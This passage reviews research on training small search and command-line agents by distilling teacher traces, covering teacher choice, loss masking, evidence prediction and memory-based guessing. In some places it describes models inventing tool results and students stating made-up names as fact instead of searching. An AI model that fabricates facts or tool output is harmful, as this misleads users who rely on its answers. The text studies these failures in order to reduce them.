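The best students came from the weakest teacher and the worst from the strongest. GLM-5 is stronger than Qwen3.5-Plus and taught at least as well, so the ranking was not completely reversed. Four teachers are too few to establish a general rule, but the experiment shows that a model's own score is a poor guide to how well it teaches.

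DeepSeek's traces are the longest, so length might explain the result. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran DeepSeek five times on each of 1,100 hard tasks and compared training on its shortest and longest successful traces. The 32-billion-parameter student did slightly better when trained on the shortest traces (13.9% against 12.7%).

DeepSeek's advantage doesn't seem to come from making more mistakes and so giving its students more examples of recovering from them. The researchers removed every task on which any teacher's trace contained an error message, leaving 1,700 tasks. DeepSeek's student still came first with 19.1%, followed by GLM-5's with 15.4%, Qwen's with 11.2% and Claude's with 10.5%. DeepSeek's student lost only 1.5 points with about a fifth as many traces, while the others lost between 4 and 6.

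### Traces that are easy to imitate

A student may learn best from a teacher whose style is close to its own. *SearchArt* uses only teachers from Alibaba's Qwen family, to which its student also belongs, though the stated reason is to keep the traces' format consistent. A common measure of closeness is training loss, which is low when the student predicts the teacher's next token well.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that a student can reach a lower loss and still do worse on tests. They gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, and kept only correct solutions to the same problems. Students trained on R1's solutions reached a loss of 0.2 to 0.3, against about 0.6 for gpt-oss. A loss of 0.25 means that the student gives the teacher's actual next token a typical probability of 78%,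 and a loss of 0.6 means 55%. Yet all four students did better on five mathematics tests after training on gpt-oss's solutions. The advantage was about 5 points for three of them and 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B (50.5% against 29.5%).

Part of the difference in loss arose because R1's solutions contain more routine tokens, such as simple sums, which are easy to predict and lower the average loss. The two teachers' losses were much closer at the important turning points in the reasoning.

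R1 also switches between ideas more than gpt-oss does. Li and colleagues had a language model label each reasoning step, and 33.3% of R1's steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 often proposed one approach after another before developing either, and its students learned to do the same. When the researchers removed the 10% of R1's solutions with the most steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively", students' average scores rose by 0.8 to 3.6 points. Removing the longest 20% instead lowered the scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

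That last result may not conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that shorter traces taught slightly better. They compared long and short traces for the same tasks, whereas Li and colleagues deleted the longest solutions across all their problems, which probably removed many of the hardest problems. A search developer could reasonably prefer the shorter of two good traces for one question and still keep the questions that need long traces.

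The finding about branching is harder to apply to search. A mathematician can often test an idea by thinking it through, but a search agent may need to look up several candidates before it can rule any out. The equivalent bad habit for a search agent would be to list many candidates in its thoughts without searching for any of them.

### Traces that show the work

Yang and colleagues think DeepSeek teaches well because it checks more. It tends to list a folder before creating a file there, and to read a file before editing it. Claude more often makes the edit directly. To measure this, the researchers take all the commands that change something and calculate the share for which an earlier command had inspected the relevant file or folder:

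inspection ratio = (changes preceded by a relevant inspection) / (all changes)

This measure, called the Targeted Observation Ratio, is 13.4% for DeepSeek, 7.3% for GLM-5, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 2.5% for Claude. The 32-billion-parameter students' scores rank in the same order.

To test whether the inspections themselves were useful, the researchers masked the inspection-only turns in DeepSeek's traces. The students could still read these turns and their results, but no longer learned to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the smaller one's from 10.5% to 3.8%. The students evidently benefited from learning to make inspections themselves, beyond reading the results of DeepSeek's.

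That test also removed about 40% of the turns from training, which could have hurt the students whatever the turns contained. A smaller experiment controlled for this by masking the same number of turns in three ways. The larger student scored 19.7% when the masked inspections were unrelated to a later change, 19.1% when they were chosen at random, and about 17% when they were related to one. Inspections related to a later change therefore seem to matter more, although the effect is only a few points.

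The most convincing evidence comes from changing how a single teacher works. Yang and colleagues told Claude to inspect the files thoroughly before changing anything, and collected new traces for the same 8,100 tasks. Its inspection ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, closing about four fifths of the gap with DeepSeek. The extra checking helped even a strong model like Claude, whose own success rate on the full set of tasks rose from 88.7% to 95.4%.

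Failed traces also support the explanation. The larger student scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failures, slightly more than it had with 8,100 of Claude's original successes. The smaller student scored only 3.5%, so a student may need to be fairly capable to learn good habits from failed attempts.

### What this means for search

These results carry over to search only in part. A command-line agent can damage a file by changing it without reading it first, whereas nearly all of a search agent's actions only gather information. A comparable measure for search would be the share of facts in the queries and the final answer that came from earlier evidence. In a good lighthouse trace, the name Ada Thornbury comes from the first search and Port Ellery from the second, so the share is 100%. If the teacher skips the first search and supplies the name from memory, the share is 50%.

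Strong teachers have more opportunity to skip steps in search tasks than in command-line tasks. A large model may well remember who designed a lighthouse and so not look it up, but no model can remember the contents of a folder that someone has just created for a test. When a teacher skips a search this way, its trace depends on a fact that a small student doesn't have.

Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they compared three possible teachers on the same questions:

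| Teacher | Tool calls per question | Share that opened a page |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.14 | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.67 | 21.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4.92 | 21.3% |

According to Wu and colleagues, the flagship commercial models often used their stored knowledge to narrow the candidates to a handful in the first step, then searched only to confirm the answer. They argue that gpt-oss-120b has less stored knowledge of subjects such as the arts and social sciences, so it has to search for facts the others already have. Its traces therefore suit students with little stored knowledge.

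The evidence that this makes better students is indirect. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 4,000 gpt-oss traces, and it matched or beat WebExplorer, an earlier agent of the same size trained on 13,000 traces. But the two projects also used different questions, and Wu and colleagues did not train a student on Claude's or GLM's traces for comparison. They also did not report the teachers' success rates on those questions, so some of gpt-oss's extra calls may have been wasted.

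A gap in knowledge and a lack of visible work are hard to separate in search, because a teacher that can recall a fact has no need to look it up, but they suggest different remedies. If the main problem is that the strong teacher leaves out steps, developers can still use it but instruct it to look up every fact before using it, much as Yang and colleagues told Claude to inspect its files. They could also filter out traces in which the teacher commits to a candidate before finding any evidence for it. Those measures may not be enough if the teacher's knowledge still shapes which searches it chooses, and a less knowledgeable teacher could then be better. It would help to compare three students trained on traces for the same questions: one on a strong teacher's ordinary traces, one on its traces under the look-everything-up instruction, and one on gpt-oss's traces. None of the search studies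 described here has made that comparison.

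## How is the student trained on the traces, and how much does it gain?

Developers train the student on the chosen traces by supervised fine-tuning. A training program calculates the loss, a measure of how poorly the student predicts each next token, and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce it. A few hundred adjustments can be enough to teach search-tool use to a model that could not use such a tool at all.

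### The loss and the mask

The standard loss is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ mᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that a student with weights θ gives to a token, x is the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the trace in order. The loss mask m is 1 for each token of a thought or action, including the final answer, and 0 for each token of evidence.

The student still reads the masked evidence. In the lighthouse trace, the name "Thornbury" appears first in the evidence from step 1 and then in the query of step 2. Nothing before the first appearance reveals the name, so the student could predict it there only from memory. When writing the query, the student can copy it from the evidence. If the student gives the name a probability of 0.9 in the query, the loss for that token is about 0.1, and at 0.001 the loss is 6.9. Because the mask leaves the first appearance out of the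 loss and keeps the second, training rewards the student for taking names from the evidence, not for memorizing them.

Most of a search trace is evidence. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that evidence made up over 85% of the text in agents' contexts by the end of their attempts at BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. (The "masking" in that title means deleting old evidence from the context, which has nothing to do with the loss.)

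Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, with 850 of evidence, 120 of thoughts and 30 of actions. Masking the evidence leaves 150 tokens in the loss. Without the mask, 85% of the tokens in the loss would be text that the student will never have to write. The evidence would probably account for even more of the loss itself, because web pages are harder to predict than a teacher's routine phrases. If the average loss per token were 0.6 for the teacher's tokens and 2.0 for the evidence, the teacher's tokens would contribute 90 to the total and the evidence 1,700, or 95%. The student would mostly learn how search results are worded, and it could lower much of the remaining loss only by memorizing the facts in them.

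Verma (2026) gives another reason for the mask in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which is that a model trained to predict tool results may learn to invent them instead of calling the tool. In normal use, the software limits this danger by supplying the real result after each query, but the student can still write an imagined result inside a thought.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small language model, contains the most direct test on search traces. The developers trained the model on web research traces in three ways. Without masking, the results were mixed and planning got worse. Masking the tool results brought an immediate improvement, and masking the instructions and the user's question as well worked best.

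Developers also differ in how they weight the tokens included in the loss. *DocDancer* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about long documents, divides the loss by the number of counted tokens, so a trace with long thoughts has no more influence than one with short thoughts. *AgentTune* (2026) counts each token of a tool call twice, on the grounds that a malformed call does more harm than clumsy prose. In the 1,000-token example, this would raise the actions' share of the counted total from 20% to 33%.

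Mistakes in the mask are easy to make and hard to notice. Verma describes one that affects Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. A widely used training library finds the model's own text by looking for markers in the template that formats conversations, but the Qwen3.5 template has no such markers. Some versions of the library stop with an error. Otherwise the mask is all zeros, and training continues although the student learns nothing. Verma recommends checking automatically that some tokens count towards the loss and that no tool results do, then inspecting one trace and its mask by eye.

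### Agent traces against worked solutions

Kang and colleagues used the standard masked loss in the most thorough comparison between copying searches and copying solutions. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the students were models from the same family with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training questions were 1,000 hard ones from HotpotQA and 2,000 from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The teacher attempted each question once, and the researchers removed the traces with wrong answers, leaving about 2,000.

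Each action in these traces is a short Python program that can do a calculation or call a function that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in each student, using a method called LoRA that takes little compute. They went through the traces twice in batches of eight, updating the added weights about 500 times.

For comparison, they trained other students on the teacher's worked solutions. One group had no access to outside text. The other received retrieved passages with each question, in both training and testing, but could not search for more.

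There were eight tests. Four were factual (HotpotQA, Bamboogle, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA) and four mathematical (MATH500, GSM-Hard, AIME and OlymMATH). HotpotQA and MATH500 contain the same kinds of question as the training set, and the other six are out-of-domain tests. The table gives average scores across all eight, in percent:

| Student size | Agent before training | Worked solutions | Worked solutions with retrieval | Agent traces |
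|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.8 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 7.9 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 |
| 3 billion | 21.2 | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 |
| 7 billion | 36.5 | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 |

The students trained on agent traces did best at every size. The teacher averaged 46.0 as an agent and 39.5 when it wrote out solutions without tools. The 7-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher than its much larger teacher did without tools.

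The comparison with retrieval matters most for search, because both groups had access to Wikipedia. On the four factual tests alone, the agents led by about 5 points at the two smallest sizes, 8 points at 3 billion parameters and 13 at 7 billion. A single retrieval finds passages that resemble the question, so for the lighthouse question it would probably miss the page on Thornbury's childhood, which doesn't mention lighthouses.

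Larger students may benefit more because they search more. Kang and colleagues found that students searched more when they were larger and when the questions were harder. The smaller students often relied on the first document they found, even when it did not contain the answer.

A student's gain also depended on what it could do before training. The two smallest models could hardly work as agents at first, mostly because they wrote code that was wrong or would not run. They improved by 17 to 20 points, so much of that gain must have come from learning to write valid actions. The 7-billion-parameter model could already use the tools when given instructions, and training added only 3.4 points.

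Some of the agent students' lead over the students trained on worked solutions without retrieval could come from extra training examples. On the HotpotQA training questions, the teacher was right 59.3% of the time as an agent but only 40.9% of the time without tools. After filtering, this left about 590 HotpotQA examples for the agent students and about 410 for the other group.

MATH500 was the exception, where the two smallest agents did about as well as students trained on worked solutions, but the larger ones did clearly worse, scoring 54.0% against 61.8% at 3 billion parameters and 62.2% against 72.6% at 7 billion. Kang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen2.5 models had already trained on so much written-out mathematics of this kind that switching to the agent format made them worse at it. The teacher also did worse as an agent, scoring 69.2% against 79.2% without tools.

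Code is also poorly suited to some problems. When asked for the exact angle whose sine is −1/2, the 3-billion-parameter agent correctly calculated −0.5236, but then converted it to 5π/6 instead of −π/6. The student trained on worked solutions got it right by reasoning about the angle directly.

### Better first thoughts, and eight tries at each step

Kang and colleagues added two techniques, one for making the traces and one for using the finished student.

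The first-thought prefix is meant to address the teacher's poor performance in mathematics when it works as an agent. Without tools, the teacher tended to start with a plan, such as "To solve this problem, we need to identify...". As an agent, it was more likely to start with an announcement, such as "I will calculate the sum...", and go straight to the code. The researchers therefore asked the teacher to solve each question without tools, placed the first step of that solution at the start of the agent's first thought, and had the teacher continue from there as an agent. The students learn from the resulting traces and need no prefix when they answer questions themselves.

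On the hardest MATH training problems, the prefix raised the teacher's success rate from 58.4% to 67.1%. On HotpotQA, where the agent format had not been a problem, it made little difference (60.8% against 59.3%). The students' averages rose by 0.7 to 1.1 points at the three smaller sizes and by 2.4 points at 7 billion parameters. Part of this gain may come from having more training data, since a more successful teacher leaves about 8% more traces after filtering.

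The prefix also made the students search less. The first step of a worked solution often states a fact from memory, and students trained on such openings learn to do the same. One question in Bamboogle asks who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. The student trained with the prefix named Euclid from memory, and first searched for "where did Euclid live". It relied on a passage about Euclid, Ohio, and answered that Moses Cleaveland founded the city. The student trained without the prefix first searched for "founder of geometry" and found a passage saying that Euclid was active in Alexandria. It then ran the same search as the other student and went on to give the right answer, Alexander the Great.

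The student recalled the name correctly, but by skipping the search it missed the surrounding text that would have told it which Euclid to look for. The prefix raised scores on Bamboogle at every student size, but on MuSiQue, whose questions need more steps, it lowered them at three sizes and left the fourth unchanged. Liu, Sun and colleagues later took the opposite approach with their Always-Search Policy, which trains students to search even when they might know the answer.

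The other addition, self-consistent action generation, uses more computing time when the student is in use. At each step the student writes eight different thoughts, each with an action in the form of a program. The software runs all eight programs, discards any that fail, and keeps one that gave the most common output. If two programs return 12, one returns 15 and five crash, the agent continues with one of the programs that returned 12.

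Adding this to the prefix raised the averages by 2.0, 1.4, 2.2 and 0.3 points, from the smallest student to the largest. With both additions, the students averaged 21.9, 30.5, 36.6 and 42.6. Each of the three smaller students then matched or beat the next larger student trained on worked solutions, and the largest matched or beat the 32-billion-parameter teacher working without tools. This is the paper's main claim. At the smallest size it depends on the additions, because the plain 0.5-billion-parameter agent scored 19.2, below the 21.2 of the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on solutions.

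Voting on outputs suits arithmetic better than search. Correct programs for the same calculation give the same number, but sensible queries for the same question usually return different passages, so a majority vote is less informative. At 3 billion parameters, voting added more than 4 points on the mathematical tests and nothing on the factual ones. Almost half of the rise in the overall average came from seven more correct answers on AIME, which has only 90 problems but counts as much as any other test.

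All these results come from one teacher and one family of models, with one trace per question. A teacher specialized in writing code made almost no difference, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average by 0.4 points. During training, the students always continued from the teacher's earlier steps, so they had no practice in recovering from their own mistakes.

### Separate losses for thoughts and actions

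The standard loss treats a token of a thought and a token of an action alike. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model*, argue that this blurs the difference between planning and acting, and give each its own loss:

L = λᵣ Σᵢ mᵢʳ KLᵢ + λₐ Σᵢ mᵢᵃ KLᵢ

The mask mʳ picks out the thoughts and mᵃ the actions, while λᵣ and λₐ set how much each matters. KLᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's:

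KL = Σᵥ p_T(v) log (p_T(v) / p_S(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so the student learns which other tokens the teacher gave high probability, as well as the one the teacher produced. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which most companies that sell access to large models do not fully provide.

The method beat a token-by-token baseline by about 4 points on HotpotQA at each of three student sizes. On household tasks in a text game, a student with 340 million parameters succeeded 56.3% of the time when trained with separate losses for thought and action tokens. It succeeded 52.7% of the time with only the thought loss, 49.5% with only the action loss, and 48.2% with a single loss covering both kinds of token.

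That last result is puzzling because Liu, Kong and colleagues set both weights to 1. The two losses then add up to a single masked loss that counts every thought and action token equally, so splitting it cannot change what the student learns. Something else must have differed between the two runs. Perhaps the undivided version also counted prompts and other text outside the thoughts and actions. If so, the experiment supports ordinary loss masking, not separating the thought and action losses.

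The HotpotQA results also have little to do with search, because the method treats only the final answer as an action and everything before it as a thought. The printed example is a worked solution in which the agent states from memory that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and was born in Shrewsbury, then answers "Shrewsbury". The scores are hard to compare with other work too. The teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the 2019 model GPT-2, is listed with a success rate of 78.5% on HotpotQA, nearly twice GPT-4's exact-match score in Chen and colleagues' tests.

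Weighting thought and action tokens unequally, as in *AgentTune*, would make a real difference to training. A trace usually has many more thought tokens than action tokens, which is an argument for giving actions more weight, but neither paper's evidence shows how much more.

### Training on the evidence as well

A more serious challenge to the standard mask came in September 2026. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained students to predict the evidence as well as the teacher's words. Their reasoning is that a student that can predict what a command will do has learned something useful for choosing commands, even though it will never have to write the output itself. Their loss is

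L = − (Σ_A log p + λ Σ_E log p) / (|A| + λ|E|)

where A is the set of tokens the teacher wrote, E is the set of evidence tokens, and |A| and |E| are their numbers. Setting λ to 0 gives the standard masked loss. The main experiments set it to 1, so that all tokens count equally.

Zhang and colleagues trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work at a command line, using 50,000 traces from the teacher DeepSeek-V3.2. About 45% of the tokens in these traces are terminal output. The researchers then trained every student with the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other tasks. The method, GRPO, has the student try each task several times and makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the average for that task.

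The final test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts:

| Student and loss | Before RL, 1 attempt | Before RL, 16 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | After RL, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, evidence masked | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| 4 billion, evidence counted | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
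| 8 billion, evidence masked | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| 8 billion, evidence counted | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

(RL stands for reinforcement learning.)

Before reinforcement learning, training the students to predict the evidence brought no clear benefit, and the larger student did slightly worse with it. After reinforcement learning, the smaller student did better with it on both measures. The larger student was less likely to solve a task in a single attempt, but over 16 attempts it solved 24 tasks, against 21 without evidence prediction. On a separate set of code-editing tasks, the smaller student solved 13.9% in one attempt, against 9.7% when the evidence was masked in training.

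These differences are modest. With 16 attempts, each score has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the larger student's 3.4-point lead is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The standard errors cover only random variation between attempts, and retraining the same student could also shift the scores, as it did in Slinko and colleagues' software-repair experiments.

Varying λ gives some further support. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1. After reinforcement learning, the larger student's score over eight attempts rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while its score for a single attempt fell from 12.3% to 11.0%. More weight on the evidence seems to give a student a wider range of workable approaches but make it somewhat less consistent.

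### Why predicting the output might help

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each student could predict terminal output. Ordinary masked training, which leaves that output out of the loss, made students better at imitating the teacher's commands but worse at predicting the output than the model had been before any training on traces. Including the output in the loss prevented this decline.

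During reinforcement learning, students trained on the evidence also varied the details of their commands more, such as settings and file names, although the first few tokens of each command were as predictable as the other students'. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, but the default memory of 128 megabytes was too small. The student trained on evidence tried several configurations and eventually succeeded with 1,024 megabytes, while the others kept relaunching the machine with nearly the same settings. Adding randomness to the masked student's choices did not have the same effect.

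The researchers ran several controls to find out which part of the training mattered:

- Students trained to predict evidence in one pass and actions in the next ended up no better than ordinary masked students over 16 attempts. The benefit requires learning both together.
- Students trained only on the evidence solved nothing.
- When each command came with output from a different trace, the larger student's score for a single attempt, before reinforcement learning, fell from 7.9% to 3.7%.
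- When unrelated computer logs replaced the output, the score stayed at 7.9%.

The last two results are hard to interpret. Mismatched output looks relevant, so it may have misled the student, whereas a student can learn to ignore logs that are plainly unrelated to the task. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues did not put either of these students through reinforcement learning. The main benefit appears only after that stage, so the controls don't establish that the benefit comes from predicting the true consequences of each command. Training on mismatched output made the student's commands more varied, while training on unrelated logs did not, which is indirect evidence for that explanation.

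### Is terminal output like a web page?

A student model with knowledge of how computers work can predict much of a terminal's output from the command. The terminal repeats the command, and if the command creates a folder, listing the contents will show it. In these traces, every output also begins with the same header. The students learned more than this header, since they also improved on other parts of the output, including error messages.

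A query determines much less of what comes back. After "Marrick Point lighthouse designer", a student can expect a passage about the lighthouse that perhaps names an engineer, but it can't work out that the engineer is Ada Thornbury. The predictable part could still be worth learning. A student that expects an overly specific query to return nothing, or a common surname to return the wrong person, could write better queries. But most of the loss on raw text would come from names, dates and phrasing that the student can predict only by memorizing them.

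The amount of evidence in a trace also matters. With λ = 1, evidence makes up 45% of the counted tokens in Zhang and colleagues' terminal traces but would make up 85% in the 1,000-token search trace. Reducing that share to 45% would require a λ of about 0.14.

Training agents to predict evidence does not always help on search and web tasks. *Model What Matters* (2026) added evidence prediction during reinforcement learning, instead of before it, and tested agents on question answering and web tasks. Predicting all the evidence gave unstable results, sometimes worse than plain reinforcement learning, while predicting only the parts useful for later decisions gave consistent improvements. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* that raw tool output is a poor training target, and that agents do better when they train on their own descriptions of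 how actions affect a task. Their method beat predicting the raw evidence in two environments, with both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

Selecting the right evidence is different from removing clutter, however. When Zhang and colleagues removed repeated lines, echoed commands and standard headers from the terminal output before training, their students did no better than with the full text.

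Masking the evidence worked better in the web research test in *Youtu-LLM*. This does not contradict the terminal results, because the test compared students only on their training on traces, and Zhang and colleagues' larger student was also slightly worse without the mask at that stage. A fair test for search would train three students on the same traces, one with the evidence masked, one counting all of it at a low weight such as 0.14, and one counting only the passages the teacher went on to use. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning before being compared. Until someone runs this test, masking the evidence is the safer choice for search students, particularly those that will have no reinforcement learning afterwards.

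## Why do students guess when they should search?

A loss mask teaches a student to take names from the evidence, but a teacher that remembers a name can skip the search that would have supplied it. A teacher that knows who designed the Marrick Point lighthouse might begin, "The designer is Ada Thornbury. Find where she grew up." It then searches only for her childhood and answers correctly, so the trace passes an outcome filter. After training on many traces like this, a student might write the following about another invented lighthouse, Corran Head:

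| Step | Thought | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The designer is Thomas Hale. Find where he grew up. | Search: Thomas Hale engineer childhood | "Thomas Hale (1820–1891), a railway engineer, grew up in Dunmere." |
| 2 | The result gives the town. | Answer: Dunmere | (none) |

The student skips the search as the teacher did, but lacks the knowledge that made skipping it safe. An engineer called Thomas Hale did exist, so a search for him returns a plausible page, which doesn't show that he had no connection with the lighthouse.

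The standard loss encourages guessing. In the shortened trace, "Thornbury" first appears in the teacher's thought, which the mask does not cover, so the student learns to name a designer at this point whether or not it knows the right one.

### Why the guess sounds certain

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why an imitator can become sure of its own guess. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert but cannot see what the expert knew, so it picks each box half the time. In the recordings, however, the chosen box always held the prize. Once the model has picked a box, it therefore predicts a prize with certainty:

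P(prize in box 1 | expert chose box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | model chose box 1) = 1/2

The model uses the first probability when it should use the second. Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion, and show that the model can avoid it by treating its own choices as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize is.

That work did not study search agents, but its argument also applies to them. In traces that have passed an outcome filter, a name the teacher states from memory is nearly always right. So the student learns to treat any name already in its thoughts as an established fact, including names it made up.

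*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student with 4 billion parameters learned the form of a task without the facts. The student had to recall a series of numbers, each leading to the next. When the questions used facts held out of its training, it followed the step-by-step format without error but got most of the numbers wrong, for example writing 0135 instead of 8135.

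Kang and colleagues' first-thought prefix led students to skip searches in the same way. A teacher that only scores the student's searches can also discourage useful ones. In *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the missing fact, and it then scored 251 of 396 searches that had helped the student lower than before.

### Training only on traces that search

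*Search, Do not Guess* is the most direct study of this problem. Liu and colleagues first counted how often Alibaba's Qwen3 models searched on HotpotQA without distillation. The 32-billion-parameter model made 3.02 searches per question, the 8-billion model 2.84 and the 1.7-billion model only 1.72, although it had the least knowledge of its own.

Some of the missing searches were formatting failures, where the small model described a search in ordinary prose and the software did not recognize it. In other cases, the model guessed instead of searching. Asked for the birth country of the director of the film *The Great Silence*, the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote that it needed to search, but never did. It first named the wrong director, Sergio Leone, then named the right one, Sergio Corbucci, but described his name as Spanish-sounding, although he was Italian.

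Ordinary distillation helped only a little. The 32-billion-parameter teacher attempted 18,000 HotpotQA questions, and Liu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student on the traces whose answers had an F1 above 0.65. The student made 1.89 searches per question and reached an F1 of 47.9, against the teacher's 60.3. The researchers then examined 66 questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. In 33 of them the student relied on a false memory or discounted what it had found, and in 23 it retrieved too little or the wrong material. Both faults occurred in 16 cases, so 40 of the 66 failures involved at least one.

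Their remedy, the Always-Search Policy, changes the traces. A stricter prompt tells the teacher to act as if it knew nothing about the world and to look up every entity and fact in the question. The researchers then discard traces that answer without searching or contain phrases such as "I remember". The student trained on the remaining traces made 2.47 searches per question. The table gives F1 scores:

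| Test | 1.7 billion, undistilled | Ordinary distillation | Always-search distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 47.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.8 | 44.1 | 58.5 | 69.9 |
| Bamboogle | 50.6 | 53.2 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| MuSiQue | 22.9 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
| Frames | 15.2 | 16.7 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| LongSeAL | 9.0 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

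The paper's abstract overstates one of these gains. It reports improvements of 17.3 points on Bamboogle and 15.3 on HotpotQA over ordinary distillation. The Bamboogle figure is right to within rounding, but 15.3 is the gap between the new student and the undistilled model. The HotpotQA gain over ordinary distillation is 9.7 points, which is still large.

The policy did not help on every test. On BrowseComp-Plus, the always-search student did no better than the ordinary one. The questions there give only vague clues, so an instruction to look up every named entity offers little guidance about where to start. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student's score fell from 20.6 to 14.4 on MuSiQue, though its scores on the other six tests rose. The paper does not explain the drop, but it may be a quirk of one training run, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama student's score on MuSiQue rose from 15.9 to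 22.3.

Some of the gain may come from telling the teacher that it can trust the search results, rather than from more searching. The stricter prompt also includes this instruction, which the ordinary prompt lacks, and distrust of good evidence was one of the faults in the 66 failures. Training a student on traces made with the trust instruction but no requirement to search would help to separate the two effects.

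The student also had help with its reading. In every run, a 32-billion-parameter model condensed the retrieved documents into one to three sentences before the student saw them. In the earlier test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 74.7% with the teacher's evidence, on questions the teacher had answered correctly, but that evidence also consisted of short summaries by a much larger model. The test therefore shows that a small model can combine a few relevant sentences, but not that it can find them in a long page.

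### Choosing questions the teacher cannot answer from memory

Developers can also prevent skipped searches by choosing subjects unfamiliar to the teacher model. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, build questions from chains of linked entries, much as NVIDIA does. Before adding an entry to a chain, they ask the teacher whether the entry is familiar, and they add it only if the answer is no.

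They tested the screening with three teachers, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K3, comparing students trained on equal numbers of screened and unscreened traces. For all three teachers, the students trained on screened traces scored higher, by 6.15 to 8.46 points. Screening raised the average length of GLM-5.1's traces from 24 turns to 32, but it raised DeepSeek's only from 39.2 to 40.1, and DeepSeek's student still gained 6.15 points. Longer traces are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, and what the teacher searches for may matter as much as how often it searches.

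The screening is rough. Without tools, Kimi-K3 could still answer 57% of the questions that began with an entry it had called unfamiliar, compared with 84% of those that began with a familiar one. A developer could combine the two remedies by using unfamiliar subjects and requiring the teacher to look up whatever it still knows.

### Should a small model ever rely on its memory?

Adaptive search, in which an agent searches only when it is unsure, saves time by skipping searches for facts the agent can already recall. Liu and colleagues argue that small models should not attempt it, because they can't identify which of the facts they recall are reliable.

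To test the idea, they trained a confidence probe for each model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, here from its last four layers, and estimates whether the model could answer a query from memory. The researchers then took the queries with the highest confidence and had the model answer them itself instead of searching. The table shows how many points each model lost on HotpotQA:

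| Share of queries answered from memory | Teacher, 32 billion | Student, supervised fine-tuning | Student, on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 | 18.0 |

(Both students have 1.7 billion parameters and trained under the Always-Search Policy.)

The teacher could answer a tenth of its queries from memory with almost no loss of accuracy, but the students lost accuracy even when they answered from memory only on the few queries where the probe was most confident.

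The students' losses, however, are almost too large to be explained by wrong memories alone. The supervised student makes 2.47 searches per question, so replacing 10% of those searches with answers from memory affects at most about a quarter of the questions. If those questions had the average score of 57.6 before the change, getting every one of them wrong would lower the overall score by about 14 points, and the reported loss is 15. Either the student's most confident memories were nearly all wrong, or answering from memory disrupted the rest of the attempt. The second explanation is plausible because these students had trained only on traces that never use memory. The probe's overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show which explanation is right, since a probe for a model that knows very little could score well by nearly always predicting failure.

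The experiment therefore shows that developers should not add adaptive search to a student trained always to search, but it does not rule out that a small model could learn to search adaptively.

*AutoSearch* (2026) provides separate evidence that small models benefit from searching more. On Bamboogle, a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving up to the largest number of searches tested. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did best with two and three searches respectively, and did worse with more.

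#### Cost and unreliable sources

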